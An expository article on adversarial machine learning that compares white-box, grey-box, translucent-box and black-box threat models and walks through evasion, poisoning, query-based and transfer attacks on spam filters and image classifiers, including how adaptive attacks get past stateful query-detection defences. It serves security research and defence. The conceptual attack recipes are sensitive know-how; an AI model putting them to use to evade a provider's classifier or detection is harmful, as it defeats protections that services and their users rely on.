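# White-box and black-box attackers in machine learning, and whether published methods make the white-box assumption realistic

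## What can an attacker know about a machine-learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while keeping it readable. Researchers describe each attack with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They usually classify the attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. A white-box attacker knows the system's internals, a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows some of the internals.

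The white-box assumption seems to credit the attacker with too much knowledge, since many companies keep the internals of their products secret. One argument for it is that companies publish their methods, so an outsider can reconstruct much of what an insider knows. Whether an outsider can do this depends on what the internals are, and a spam filter is simple enough that we can list them all.

### Training and attacking a spam filter

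Suppose an email provider wants to separate spam from ordinary mail. It collects old messages and has people mark each one as spam or not. These labeled messages are the training data. The provider then turns each message into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest design uses one feature for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. Finally, the provider picks a kind of model. A linear model multiplies each feature by its own number, called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the message as spam if the total is above zero.

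A learning algorithm sets the filter's weights. It starts from arbitrary values and uses an objective function, or loss, to measure how badly the filter does on the training data. Then it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times. In an invented example, the learned weights might be +2.0 for "prize", +1.2 for "free", −0.8 for "invoice" and −1.5 for "meeting", with a constant of −1. A message containing "prize" and "free" then scores 2.2 and goes to the spam folder. A neural network learns its weights in much the same way, but it has far more of them, arranged in layers. Engineers call the layout of these layers the architecture.

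A spammer can attack this system at two points. An evasion attack changes the message and leaves the filter alone. Biggio and Roli describe the standard tricks of misspelling words that count against a message and adding words that count in its favour. Writing "pr1ze" for "prize" lowers the score by 2.0 to 0.2, and adding "invoice" lowers it to −0.6, so the filter lets the message through. The altered email is an adversarial example, an input changed, usually slightly, to make the model err.

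A spammer who has the weights of a linear filter can see which words to add and which to remove, because each weight is the amount by which the score changes when its word is added or removed. The weights are therefore the gradient of the score with respect to the message. (The gradient used in training is a different one, taken with respect to the weights while the messages are held fixed.) In a neural network, the gradient with respect to the input differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to compute it each time, still using the weights.

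Data poisoning happens earlier. Providers retrain their filters on fresh mail, some of which comes from spammers. A spammer might send thousands of junk messages stuffed with "invoice" and "meeting". Recipients mark them as spam, the next round of training pushes up the weights of those two words, and the filter begins to block legitimate business mail. These attacks are nearly as old as the field. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first poisoning of spam classifiers to 2008. When the spammer sends the poisoned mail, the weights it is meant to corrupt do not exist yet, and much of the confusion over the word "white-box" comes from this.

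### Attacker knowledge as a tuple

Biggio and Roli write what an attacker knows as a tuple of four components, (D, X, f, w). D is the training data. X is the feature set, here the list of words that the filter looks for. The third component, f, is the learning algorithm along with the objective it minimises, and w is the set of trained parameters, meaning the weights. (They put the hyperparameters under w as well: settings such as the size of each training step, which engineers choose and the algorithm does not learn.)

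A perfect-knowledge, or white-box, attacker has all four kinds of knowledge. Few real spammers would know this much, but testing against such an attacker gives an upper bound on the damage.

The limited-knowledge or grey-box attacker typically has X and f but neither D nor w. This spammer collects similar mail and trains a filter on it, obtaining weights that approximate the real ones. The spammer's filter is a surrogate model, and the spammer hopes for transfer, meaning that a message that fools the surrogate also fools the target. Biggio and Roli mark every substitute with a hat, so this attacker's knowledge is written (D̂, X, f, ŵ). An attacker who must also guess the kind of algorithm has (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).

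The zero-knowledge or black-box attacker, written (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), knows the least. The hats mean that the attacker has only an estimate of each component, but no component is missing. Biggio and Roli insist on this, since even a spammer who has read nothing about the filter knows that it examines the content of emails and was trained on spam and ordinary mail. Their own example is a detector that analyzes malicious programs as they run. Adding code that never executes would not change its output, so an attacker has to find out at least what kind of features it uses.

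The tuple leaves out three things that matter to an attack. One is the defence, meaning any extra mechanism the provider has added against attackers. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) treat knowledge of the defence as a separate category from knowledge of the model, the data and the training. They distinguish full awareness, where the attacker knows the defence method and its parameters, from partial awareness, where the attacker knows only the method. Researchers call an attack adaptive when it is designed around the particular defence it faces.

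An attacker may also be able to query the system. A spammer, for example, can open an account with the email provider, send messages to it and see which folder they reach. NIST classes query access as a capability rather than as knowledge, which seems right, since queries are a way of acquiring knowledge. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, adds that it matters whether the attacker sees only the model's decision or also its probabilities.

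The last thing an attacker might know is the randomness used in training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) describes training as a procedure with a random input r, which in the notation used here is w ← train(f, D, r). This input includes, for example, the arbitrary starting values of the weights. For a linear filter with a typical objective, r hardly matters, because there is a single best set of weights and every run ends close to it, so anyone with D, X and f can compute w. A neural network has many sets of weights that do about equally well, and two runs on the same data end in different ones. An outsider could therefore know D, X and f for a company's network and still not have its weights.

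An attacker can have two kinds of inside knowledge. *Weight knowledge* means having the trained weights and the architecture. *Process knowledge* means knowing the learning algorithm, the architecture and the training data, or at least the kind of source the data come from (their distribution), but not the resulting weights.

### How authors use the labels

In work on evasion, "white-box" nearly always means that the attacker knows the model's weights. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines a white-box attacker as one with complete knowledge of the architecture and parameters, and NIST does the same in its pages on evasion. NIST's general definition is less clear. It refers to full knowledge of the system, then lists training data, architecture and hyperparameters but not weights, though "full" presumably includes them. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and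 colleagues, 2016) uses the term much more loosely, for an attacker who has "some information about the model or its original training data", which would include anyone who has read a paper on the filter's design.

In work on poisoning, "white-box" usually means that the attacker knows the training process. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning (2018)* assumes that its white-box attacker knows the whole stream of training data and its order, the class of model, the training algorithm, the hyperparameters and any defences. It does not assume that the attacker knows the final weights. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks (2020)* gives its white-box attacker the clean training data and the hyperparameters, and acknowledges that even this exaggerates what a real attacker would have.

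The difference comes from how poisoning works. *Manipulating Machine Learning (2018)*, a study of poisoning in regression (models that predict a number instead of a category), describes the attack as two nested optimisation problems. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses poison points to maximise the trained model's error on a set of clean examples. In the inner problem, the attacker retrains the model on the training data with the poison mixed in. The attacker therefore computes a new set of weights for each candidate batch of poison, and needs only D, X and f to do so.

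Some papers on poisoning assume that the white-box attacker also knows the model's parameters. *Manipulating Machine Learning* includes "even the trained parameters", and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning (2025)* lists parameters in its definition. These are presumably the weights of a model trained before the poison is added. In simple regression, knowing them adds little, because an attacker who has the data and the algorithm can usually calculate them.

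Papers use "grey-box" even less consistently. *Manipulating Machine Learning* uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features and the algorithm but not the training set or the weights, and who collects substitute data. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience (2020)*, which also studies regression, calls almost the same attacker grey-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification (2020)* and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence (2022)* use "grey-box" for an attacker who has the model and lacks only the defence. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems (2023)* uses it as another name for transfer attacks. NIST uses it for an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data, whom most papers on evasion would call white-box.

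The term "black-box" covers at least two very different kinds of attacker. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) collects 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. It sorts them by whether the attacker may query the target before the final attempt, by how much the target returns (a bare label, a few confidence scores or all of them), and by the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. A large group of these attackers never queries the target, a condition that *Defense That Attacks (2025)* states explicitly. They train or download a surrogate model, attack that, and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Another large group has almost no data and works from queries alone. The attacker in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors (2019)* is of this kind, and gets answers from the model without knowing its architecture, training methods or training data. *SoK* also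 identifies hybrid attackers, who use queries to improve a surrogate or use a surrogate to reduce the number of queries they need.

Chakraborty and colleagues divide black-box attackers differently again, into three types. A non-adaptive attacker has data similar to the target model's training data but cannot query the model. An adaptive attacker can query it with any inputs they choose. A strict attacker sees pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs, like a spammer who can see how a filter sorts other people's mail but has no account to test with.

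Some "black-box" attackers know a great deal. *Beware the Black-Box (2020)* gives its attacker part of the target's training data as well as query access. Fenaux and Kerschbaum tabulated what each attacker knows in the paper behind projected gradient descent, a standard evasion method. All three attackers that the paper calls black-box have the training data and the original training function, and two also have the exact architecture. This is process knowledge, or very nearly. Goodfellow had already complained in 2018 that authors used "black box" inconsistently, and asked them to state the access they allow.

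### White-box, translucent-box and black-box

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) classifies attackers by what they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, defence and all its parameters. A translucent-box attacker knows the whole process behind the parameters (architecture, defence, training algorithm and distribution of the training data) but not the parameters themselves. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

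They offer two reasons for not calling the translucent-box attacker black-box, as others do. Somebody who knows the architecture and the training algorithm is not looking at a box that is "really" black. And the work is different, since a translucent-box attacker trains surrogates where a black-box attacker issues a large number of queries. (They also tested how far a translucent-box attacker gets.)

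The three types of attacker are not strictly ordered by how much they know. Ge and colleagues note that a white-box attacker may know less than a translucent-box one in some respects, such as the distribution of the training data. But they hold that for making adversarial examples, knowing the details of the model is strictly more powerful than knowing the details of the training. That ranking is specific to evasion, since a poisoner has more use for the training data.

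The table describes the main types of attacker using the elements of the tuple, and adds columns for the defence and for queries. "Surrogate's only" means the attacker has the weights of a stand-in model but not the target's.

| Attacker | Training data D | Features X | Algorithm and objective f | Trained weights w | Defence | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, evasion (weight knowledge) | Not needed | Yes | Architecture at least | Yes | Usually yes | Not needed: can run the model |
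| White-box, poisoning (process knowledge) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not assumed | Often yes | Not needed |
| Translucent-box | Distribution | Yes | Yes | Surrogate's only | Yes | Not assumed |
| Grey-box, own data | Similar data | Yes | Yes | Surrogate's only | Varies | Sometimes |
| Grey-box, own data and own algorithm | Similar data | Yes | Substitute | Surrogate's only | Varies | Sometimes |
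| Grey-box, hidden defence | Varies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Black-box, transfer only | From none to the target's own | General kind | Usually a substitute | Surrogate's only | Varies | No |
| Black-box, queries only | General kind | General kind | No | No | Usually no | Yes |

### The argument from publication

Ge and colleagues call the translucent-box attacker a realistic assumption, "especially in an academic setting", because published papers generally describe the architecture, the training process, the defence and the exact dataset. They add that it agrees with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. An older paper on intrusion detection, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), similarly assumes, as in modern cryptography, that the attacker knows which algorithm the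 defender runs and how it works. It treats the training data and the learned model as harder to obtain, but only slightly in this case, because an attacker who eavesdrops on the protected application sees approximately the same traffic that the detector learned from.

Applying this argument to companies as well as academic papers takes an extra step, because a company can describe its method in general terms and withhold the data. The argument for companies has two versions, which are easy to confuse.

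The process version of the claim is that publication gives outsiders process knowledge. If a company describes its architecture, training algorithm and data fully enough, a reader becomes a translucent-box attacker. One can check whether companies disclose this much by reading what they publish.

The weight version is the claim that publication gives outsiders something as good as knowledge of the weights. An attacker could follow the published process to train a surrogate, attack the surrogate using its known weights, and use the result against the real system. Nobody supposes that the real system's weights can be worked out from a paper on a neural network. The weight version requires the process version to be true, the attacker to have the means to repeat the training, and attacks to transfer between two models that differ in r and probably in D. Ge and colleagues claim less, saying that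 adversarial examples made on a surrogate "may or may not work very well" against the target, depending on how much randomness the training involves.

How much of the argument an attacker needs depends on the attack. Suppose the email provider publishes a paper on its filter, with the word list, the linear model and the objective, but keeps its customers' mail private. A poisoner then has X and f but lacks D, which an attacker should have under the process version. An evader lacks w. Because the filter is so simple, a good enough substitute for D would also let the evader estimate w fairly closely. If the provider replaces the linear model with a neural network, the evader would have only a surrogate, even with the complete mail archive.

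## What can an attacker do with the weights, and with queries alone?

An attacker who wants to evade a neural network but lacks its weights can train a surrogate, or can query the real model and learn from its answers. An attacker who has the weights needs no queries, which makes that case a useful baseline for judging the burden of querying.

Most experiments on evasion use image classifiers, models that name the object in a picture. The classifier receives three numbers for each pixel, the brightness of red, green and blue, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture is a list of 150,528 numbers. An attacker can change every one of them by a tiny amount, whereas a spammer has to add or remove whole words.

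### Evasion with the weights

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(w, x + δ, y) over every δ in S

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and L is the loss. The attacker chooses δ to raise the loss while the weights w stay fixed. S is the set of permitted changes. Usually, each number in the list may move by at most a small amount ε, so that a person still sees the same picture. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and lowers the loss for that answer instead.

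The simplest way to solve this problem takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, keep only its sign, and move every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. This variant doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, so parts of the picture can change a lot.

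Goodfellow and colleagues explain the large effect of imperceptible changes by the number of inputs. Suppose a linear model has 150,528 inputs, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Let each input move by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. If every input moves in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.015. The attacker needs the weights to know which way to move each input. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

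"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made a simple linear classifier wrong on 99.9% of the altered test images and a neural network wrong on 89.4%. The change is large, but people can still read the digits.

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and in a neural network the gradient changes as the picture does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step method was designed for speed and does not look for the smallest change that works. Repeating it with smaller steps gives better results. Mądry and colleagues use the repeated form, projected gradient descent:

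xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y)))

The attacker takes a step of size α, then applies the projection Π, which sets any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker then computes a new gradient and steps again.

Mądry and colleagues tested both forms on a network they had trained to resist attack. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven projected steps and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran the repeated attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures, and the final losses for each picture were close together. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better, though they concede that rare, more damaging changes could exist that such attacks would miss.

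### A linear example

Suppose a linear model with two inputs has weights w = (3, −4) and gives x a score of 1, and its label changes when the score falls below zero. The score falls fastest along −w, where a step of length 1 lowers it by the length of w, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The shortest change that reaches the boundary between the two labels therefore has length 1/5 = 0.2. This change is (−0.12, +0.16), which lowers the score by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

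If the limit applies to each input separately, the best change lowers the first input and raises the second by the same amount. Each unit of change lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, so the attacker reaches the boundary at 1/7, or about 0.14. This is the gradient-sign method, which is exact for a linear model. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes another attack, DeepFool, that starts from the first calculation. It moves a picture straight to the nearest boundary, and uses an approximation to handle a neural network's curved boundaries.

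An attacker with the weights can try thousands of changes to an input on their own computer, without contacting the real system. The provider sees nothing until the attacker submits the finished input.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

Suppose the attacker doesn't have the weights but can query the model and see the score. The attacker queries x, then x with 0.01 added to the first input, then x with 0.01 added to the second. The scores are 1, 1.03 and 0.96. Dividing the two changes in score by 0.01 gives the missing weights, 3 and −4. This method, called finite differences, takes one more query than there are inputs. That is three queries here, and 150,529 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

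Against a neural network, the attacker would have to repeat these queries at every step. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for a network with 299-by-299-pixel images as input, a single gradient would require 536,406 queries, because they query on both sides of each number for accuracy. A targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients. They avoided most of these queries by adjusting a small batch of numbers at a time, starting with the pixels that matter most, and by searching a smaller space of changes. Their attack still needed many queries, but they report that it fooled the model without the weights about as often as the best white-box attack of the time.

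Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the number of queries by sampling random directions. They add a little random noise to the whole picture, query the result, subtract the same noise from the original, and query again. The difference between the two scores gives the slope in that direction. They multiply each direction by its slope and average the results.

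In the two-input example, the slope along (1, 1) is 3 − 4 = −1, and the slope along (1, −1) is 3 + 4 = 7. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (−1, −1) and (7, −7), which average to the exact gradient, (3, −4). Two directions at right angles are enough for an exact answer here, but for a real picture, a few dozen random directions give only a crude estimate. The attacker only needs a direction that raises the loss, though, not the steepest one, and the errors tend to cancel out over many steps. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with the estimate in place of the true gradient.

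Ilyas and colleagues tested three settings that limit the attacker's access. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees the probability of every label but can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees only the top few labels and their scores, and in the label-only setting, the attacker sees those labels without scores. The experiments for the last two settings showed the attacker only the top label, along with its score in the partial-information setting. The target was a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and each attack had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label.

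| Setting | What a query returned | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | Probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | About $22 |
| Partial-information | Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | About $113 |
| Label-only | Top label | 90% | 2.7 million | About $6,500 |

The costs in the table are based on a price that Ilyas and colleagues quote from Clarifai, an image-recognition company, which charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack cost nearly 300 times as much when both the weights and the scores were hidden as when only the weights were hidden.

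The partial-information attack works backwards. It starts from a picture that already has the wrong label the attacker wants, such as a dog, and blends in the original picture little by little, adjusting the result so that the label stays "dog". Ilyas and colleagues used it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with scores of uncertain meaning, and got the service to label a picture of skiers as a dog. (They allowed twice as large a change as in the ImageNet experiments.)

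The label-only attack has no score to work with, so it computes a substitute by adding random noise to the current picture 50 times and counting how often the label stays the same. Each substitute score takes 50 queries, which probably explains most of the 54-fold increase from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million.

### Following the boundary

Other label-only attacks use changes in the label, rather than a substitute score, to locate the boundary. They search for the point on the boundary closest to the original picture.

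The two-input example shows how. Starting from x, the attacker moves in the direction (−1, 0) until the label changes. By repeatedly halving the interval in which the change occurs, they find the boundary at a distance of 1/3. Next they tilt the direction slightly upwards and query the point at the same distance. The label there is the new one, so the boundary is closer in the tilted direction, and one query was enough to find this out. The attacker keeps the tilt, measures the new distance and tries again. The search ends at the direction (−0.6, 0.8), where the boundary is 0.2 away. That is the answer the attacker with the weights calculated directly. (The attacker still does not know the length of w, since doubling every weight and the constant would leave all the labels unchanged.)

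The first method of this kind, Boundary Attack, took random steps along the boundary and back towards the original picture. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), it needed more than 100,000 queries to find the smallest changes reliably on large datasets such as ImageNet. Later methods estimate the boundary's slope from the labels of nearby points, or exploit its geometry. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), Xu, Cheng and colleagues add momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. They report that their method uses queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. One of its two versions also uses information from surrogate models.

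Targeted attacks are harder because most directions never reach the label the attacker wants. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often a direction reaches a chosen ImageNet class. Directions based on a picture from another class succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for directions based on a picture from the target class. Their attack therefore starts from one or more pictures of the target class, generates varied directions from them, and tests each with a single query before refining one that works. They compared it with five other label-only attacks at budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and GuidedRay had the highest success rate at every budget on all three datasets, including ImageNet.

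Researchers now compare targeted label-only attacks at budgets of a few thousand queries, hundreds of times fewer than the 2.7 million used in 2018. The comparison is rough because a budget is an upper limit within which some attacks fail, while the 2018 figure is a median for an attack with a 90% success rate. Even so, hiding a model's scores protects it much less than it used to.

### Do rate limits and query detection stop these attacks?

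A provider can limit how many queries each customer sends. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) say that proper rate limiting largely counters query attacks. They state this as background and do not test it, since their experiments concern transfer attacks.

The claim depends on how many queries an attack needs. Suppose a service allowed 1,000 queries a day. The label-only attack of 2018 would then take more than seven years. An attack that used 5,000 queries would take five days, which many attackers would accept, and an attacker with several accounts could finish sooner. A stricter limit would stop more attacks, but it would also turn away customers with many pictures to classify.

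Providers can also inspect the queries' content, because an attack of this kind sends many nearly identical images, which ordinary customers seldom do. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a stateful defence as one that stores past queries, finds the one most similar to each new query, and uses the similarity to decide whether the new query belongs to an attack. The provider can then reject the query or ban the account.

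Blacklight, one of the best-known defences, compares short fingerprints of each new picture with those of every customer's past queries, so opening more accounts does not help the attacker. Its designers reported that no standard attack succeeded against it in early tests. The defence clears its records once a day, and they estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

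Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, confirmed that the standard attacks fail against Blacklight. They then made six published attacks adaptive, so that each adjusts when its queries are rejected, and ran them against four defences. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one of the adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time or more. The table gives their results for Blacklight on ImageNet, where none of these attacks succeeded in its standard form.

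| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Success when adapted | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (the random-direction method) | Scores | Targeted | 100% | 10,551 |
| SurFree | Label | Any wrong label | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Targeted | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Any wrong label | 38% | 4,262 |

Blacklight still hindered some of the attacks. Two of the label-only methods failed at least half the time, and avoiding detection took extra queries, though Feng and colleagues estimated that these would cost only $1 to $18 on commercial services. Changing the defences' settings did not help much. Banning accounts did no better, since every attack finished with fewer than 25 accounts and the quickest needed two on average.

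The attacker in these experiments did not know which defence, if any, was running, but the rejections supplied enough information to adapt. Keeping a defence secret may therefore be of little help to a provider if the defence visibly reacts to queries.

Stateful defences can also flag honest customers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can look unexpectedly alike, so a defence that compares them one pair at a time raises false alarms. Successive frames from a security camera are one example. A provider can catch more adaptive attacks by lowering the similarity threshold at which queries count as suspicious, but this also flags more honest customers.

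Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations*, try to avoid this trade-off by adding a second test. Their defence first finds groups of similar queries, using a comparison with secret random choices, and then checks whether the model's scores for those queries depend on one another over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores should be related, whereas Lee and colleagues expect the scores for camera frames to vary independently. They report catching up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for a competing defence. Their defence also withstood the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues.

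This is the best evidence that detection can work, but it has two weaknesses. Feng and colleagues designed their method years before this defence existed, so it does not target the second test. The defences it broke had also looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. The 6% false alarm rate is also a bigger problem than it looks, because attacks are rare. If a service received 10,000 honest query sequences and 10 attacks, a defence with these error rates could flag all 10 attacks along with 600 honest customers. The provider could investigate 610 cases but could hardly ban them all.

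*Rewriting the Budget* treats detection as an expense for the attacker. It counts queries that the provider flags as more expensive than others, and searches for the attack with the lowest total expense. Treating detection this way seems to fit the evidence so far. Rate limits and detection make query attacks slower and more expensive, and can stop an attacker who uses a standard method unchanged, but no published defence has held up for long against attackers who adapt to it.

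Neither measure protects much against an attacker who prepares an input on a surrogate model and submits it once. Fenaux and colleagues studied transfer attacks partly for this reason, and they conclude that making the model itself harder to fool is the most promising defense against them.

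## Can an attacker build a useful copy from a published method?

An attacker with a full description of how a company trained its model can attempt an evasion attack. The attacker repeats the training steps on the same or similar data, crafts adversarial examples on the resulting surrogate, and sends them to the target. The attack fails unless the surrogate resembles the target in the ways that make adversarial examples transfer.

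### Why the same recipe gives different weights

The starting weights are only one source of chance in training a neural network. The algorithm also processes the training data in small batches, usually in a shuffled order, and each batch changes the weights slightly differently. Many training methods deliberately add more randomness. Ge and colleagues randomly shifted, rotated and flipped the CIFAR-10 photographs they trained on, and some of their networks used dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step. A paper can describe how to make these random choices, but it rarely records the results.

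Two models with different weights can behave identically. Suppose a spam filter is a small network with one internal unit that responds to "prize", another that responds to "invoice", and a final layer that combines them. A second training run might produce the same network with its two units in the opposite order. The two lists of weights would differ when compared number by number, but the filters would give every message the same score. Their gradients with respect to the message would also be identical, so any message that evaded one would evade the other.

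Networks from separate training runs differ in more than the order of their units, but they fit the same examples and tend to learn many of the same patterns. Ge and colleagues trained 16 undefended networks on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. The networks mislabelled 4.38% of the test photographs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points. However, a transfer attack depends on the networks' gradients, and similar accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee similar gradients.

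### How close does the surrogate have to be?

In the linear example, the target has weights (3, −4) and gives the input a score of 1, and the shortest change that flips the label has length 0.2. Suppose the attacker's surrogate has weights (4, −3). The attacker moves the input in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, which is (−0.8, +0.6). Each unit of distance in this direction lowers the target's score by 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, compared with 5 in the best direction. The attacker therefore reaches the target's boundary at a distance of 1/4.8, or about 0.208, which is only 4% longer than the shortest change even though both of the surrogate's weights are wrong.

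A surrogate that points along (1, 0) misses the effect of the second input, so the attacker changes only the first. This lowers the target's score by 3 per unit and reaches the boundary after a change of 0.333.

Both results follow from the angle θ between the two gradients:

length needed = shortest possible length / cos θ

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, −4) and (4, −3) it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and 0.2/0.96 is 0.208. For (3, −4) and (1, 0) it is 3/5 = 0.6, and 0.2/0.6 is 0.333. If the cosine is zero, the attack never reaches the boundary, and if the cosine is negative, the attack pushes the input further away.

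With two inputs, a random guess has a fair chance of pointing roughly the right way. With the 150,528 inputs of a colour picture, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.0026, positive or negative. Even if it happened to be positive, a random change would have to be nearly 400 times as long as the best one to have the same effect. A surrogate whose gradient had a cosine of 0.2 with the target's would look like a poor copy, but its change would only have to be five times as long.

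The attacker also cannot see where the target's boundary lies. Suppose the surrogate (4, −3) also gives the input a score of 1. The surrogate's label flips at a distance of 0.2, where the target's score has fallen by 0.96 to 0.04. An attacker who stopped there would change the surrogate's label but not the target's. At a distance of 0.25, the target's score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the attack works on both.

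Attackers who want transfer therefore keep altering the input until the surrogate is confidently wrong. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) write in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that such high-confidence examples are widely acknowledged to transfer better, but require a larger change. This limits attackers who must keep the change small. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) argues that nobody should automatically assume transfer, because it depends strongly on how far the attacker may alter the input.

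### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis and colleagues derive the cosine rule for any model whose loss is roughly linear near the input. If the attacker makes a change of length ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, then

increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × S × R

S is the length of the target's gradient with respect to the input, and R is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. In the example with (4, −3), a change of length 0.2 gives 0.2 × 5 × 0.96 = 0.96, which matches the fall in the score calculated above. An attacker with the weights has R = 1, its maximum, so under this approximation a transfer attack can never do better than a white-box attack with the same limit on the change.

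The attacker cannot change S, the target's sensitivity. The provider can reduce it with regularisation, a penalty in the training objective that discourages large weights and makes the model smoother. Demontis and colleagues trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of several kinds of model. The strongly regularised version of each kind had smaller gradients and was harder to fool, even for an attacker who had its weights.

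They add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample of data. The formula leaves this factor out because it assumes that the loss is linear. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker's search may settle on a peak that exists only in that surrogate, and the resulting example may fail even against another model of the same kind.

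To test this account, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. The target learned from 5,900 pictures and the surrogate from 5,900 different ones, and the attacker sent no queries. The classifiers included linear models, neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees). They attacked every kind of target with examples from every differentiable surrogate. The cosine between the gradients predicted well how effectively an attack transferred compared with a white-box attack on the same target. Strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average than weakly regularised ones, and their losses also varied less between training sets.

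Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth, or 1,180 pictures, made little difference. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can get a small amount of similar data can fool most classifiers in this setting with almost no knowledge of the model. However, smooth surrogates require the attacker to make larger, more visible changes.

The random forests show that an attack can work even when the two models have little in common. Nobody can compute a gradient for a decision tree, but examples made on most of the other models fooled the forests with small changes. One tree classified an image as an "eight" if a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to make the tree classify the image as an "eight".

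A second experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each feature records whether an app has a particular property, such as a certain permission or a suspicious web address. The attacker could add up to 30 of these properties to a malicious app but could not remove any, because the malware had to keep working. The main findings held, except that the forests were much more resistant, probably because an attack that changes only a few features does not affect most of the trees.

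These results support the conclusion of the argument from publication, since outsiders can build useful surrogates, but they weaken its reasoning. The outsiders did not need a published algorithm, and often did better with a simpler model than with a faithful copy, so a provider would have gained little by keeping the algorithm secret.

### Training several surrogates

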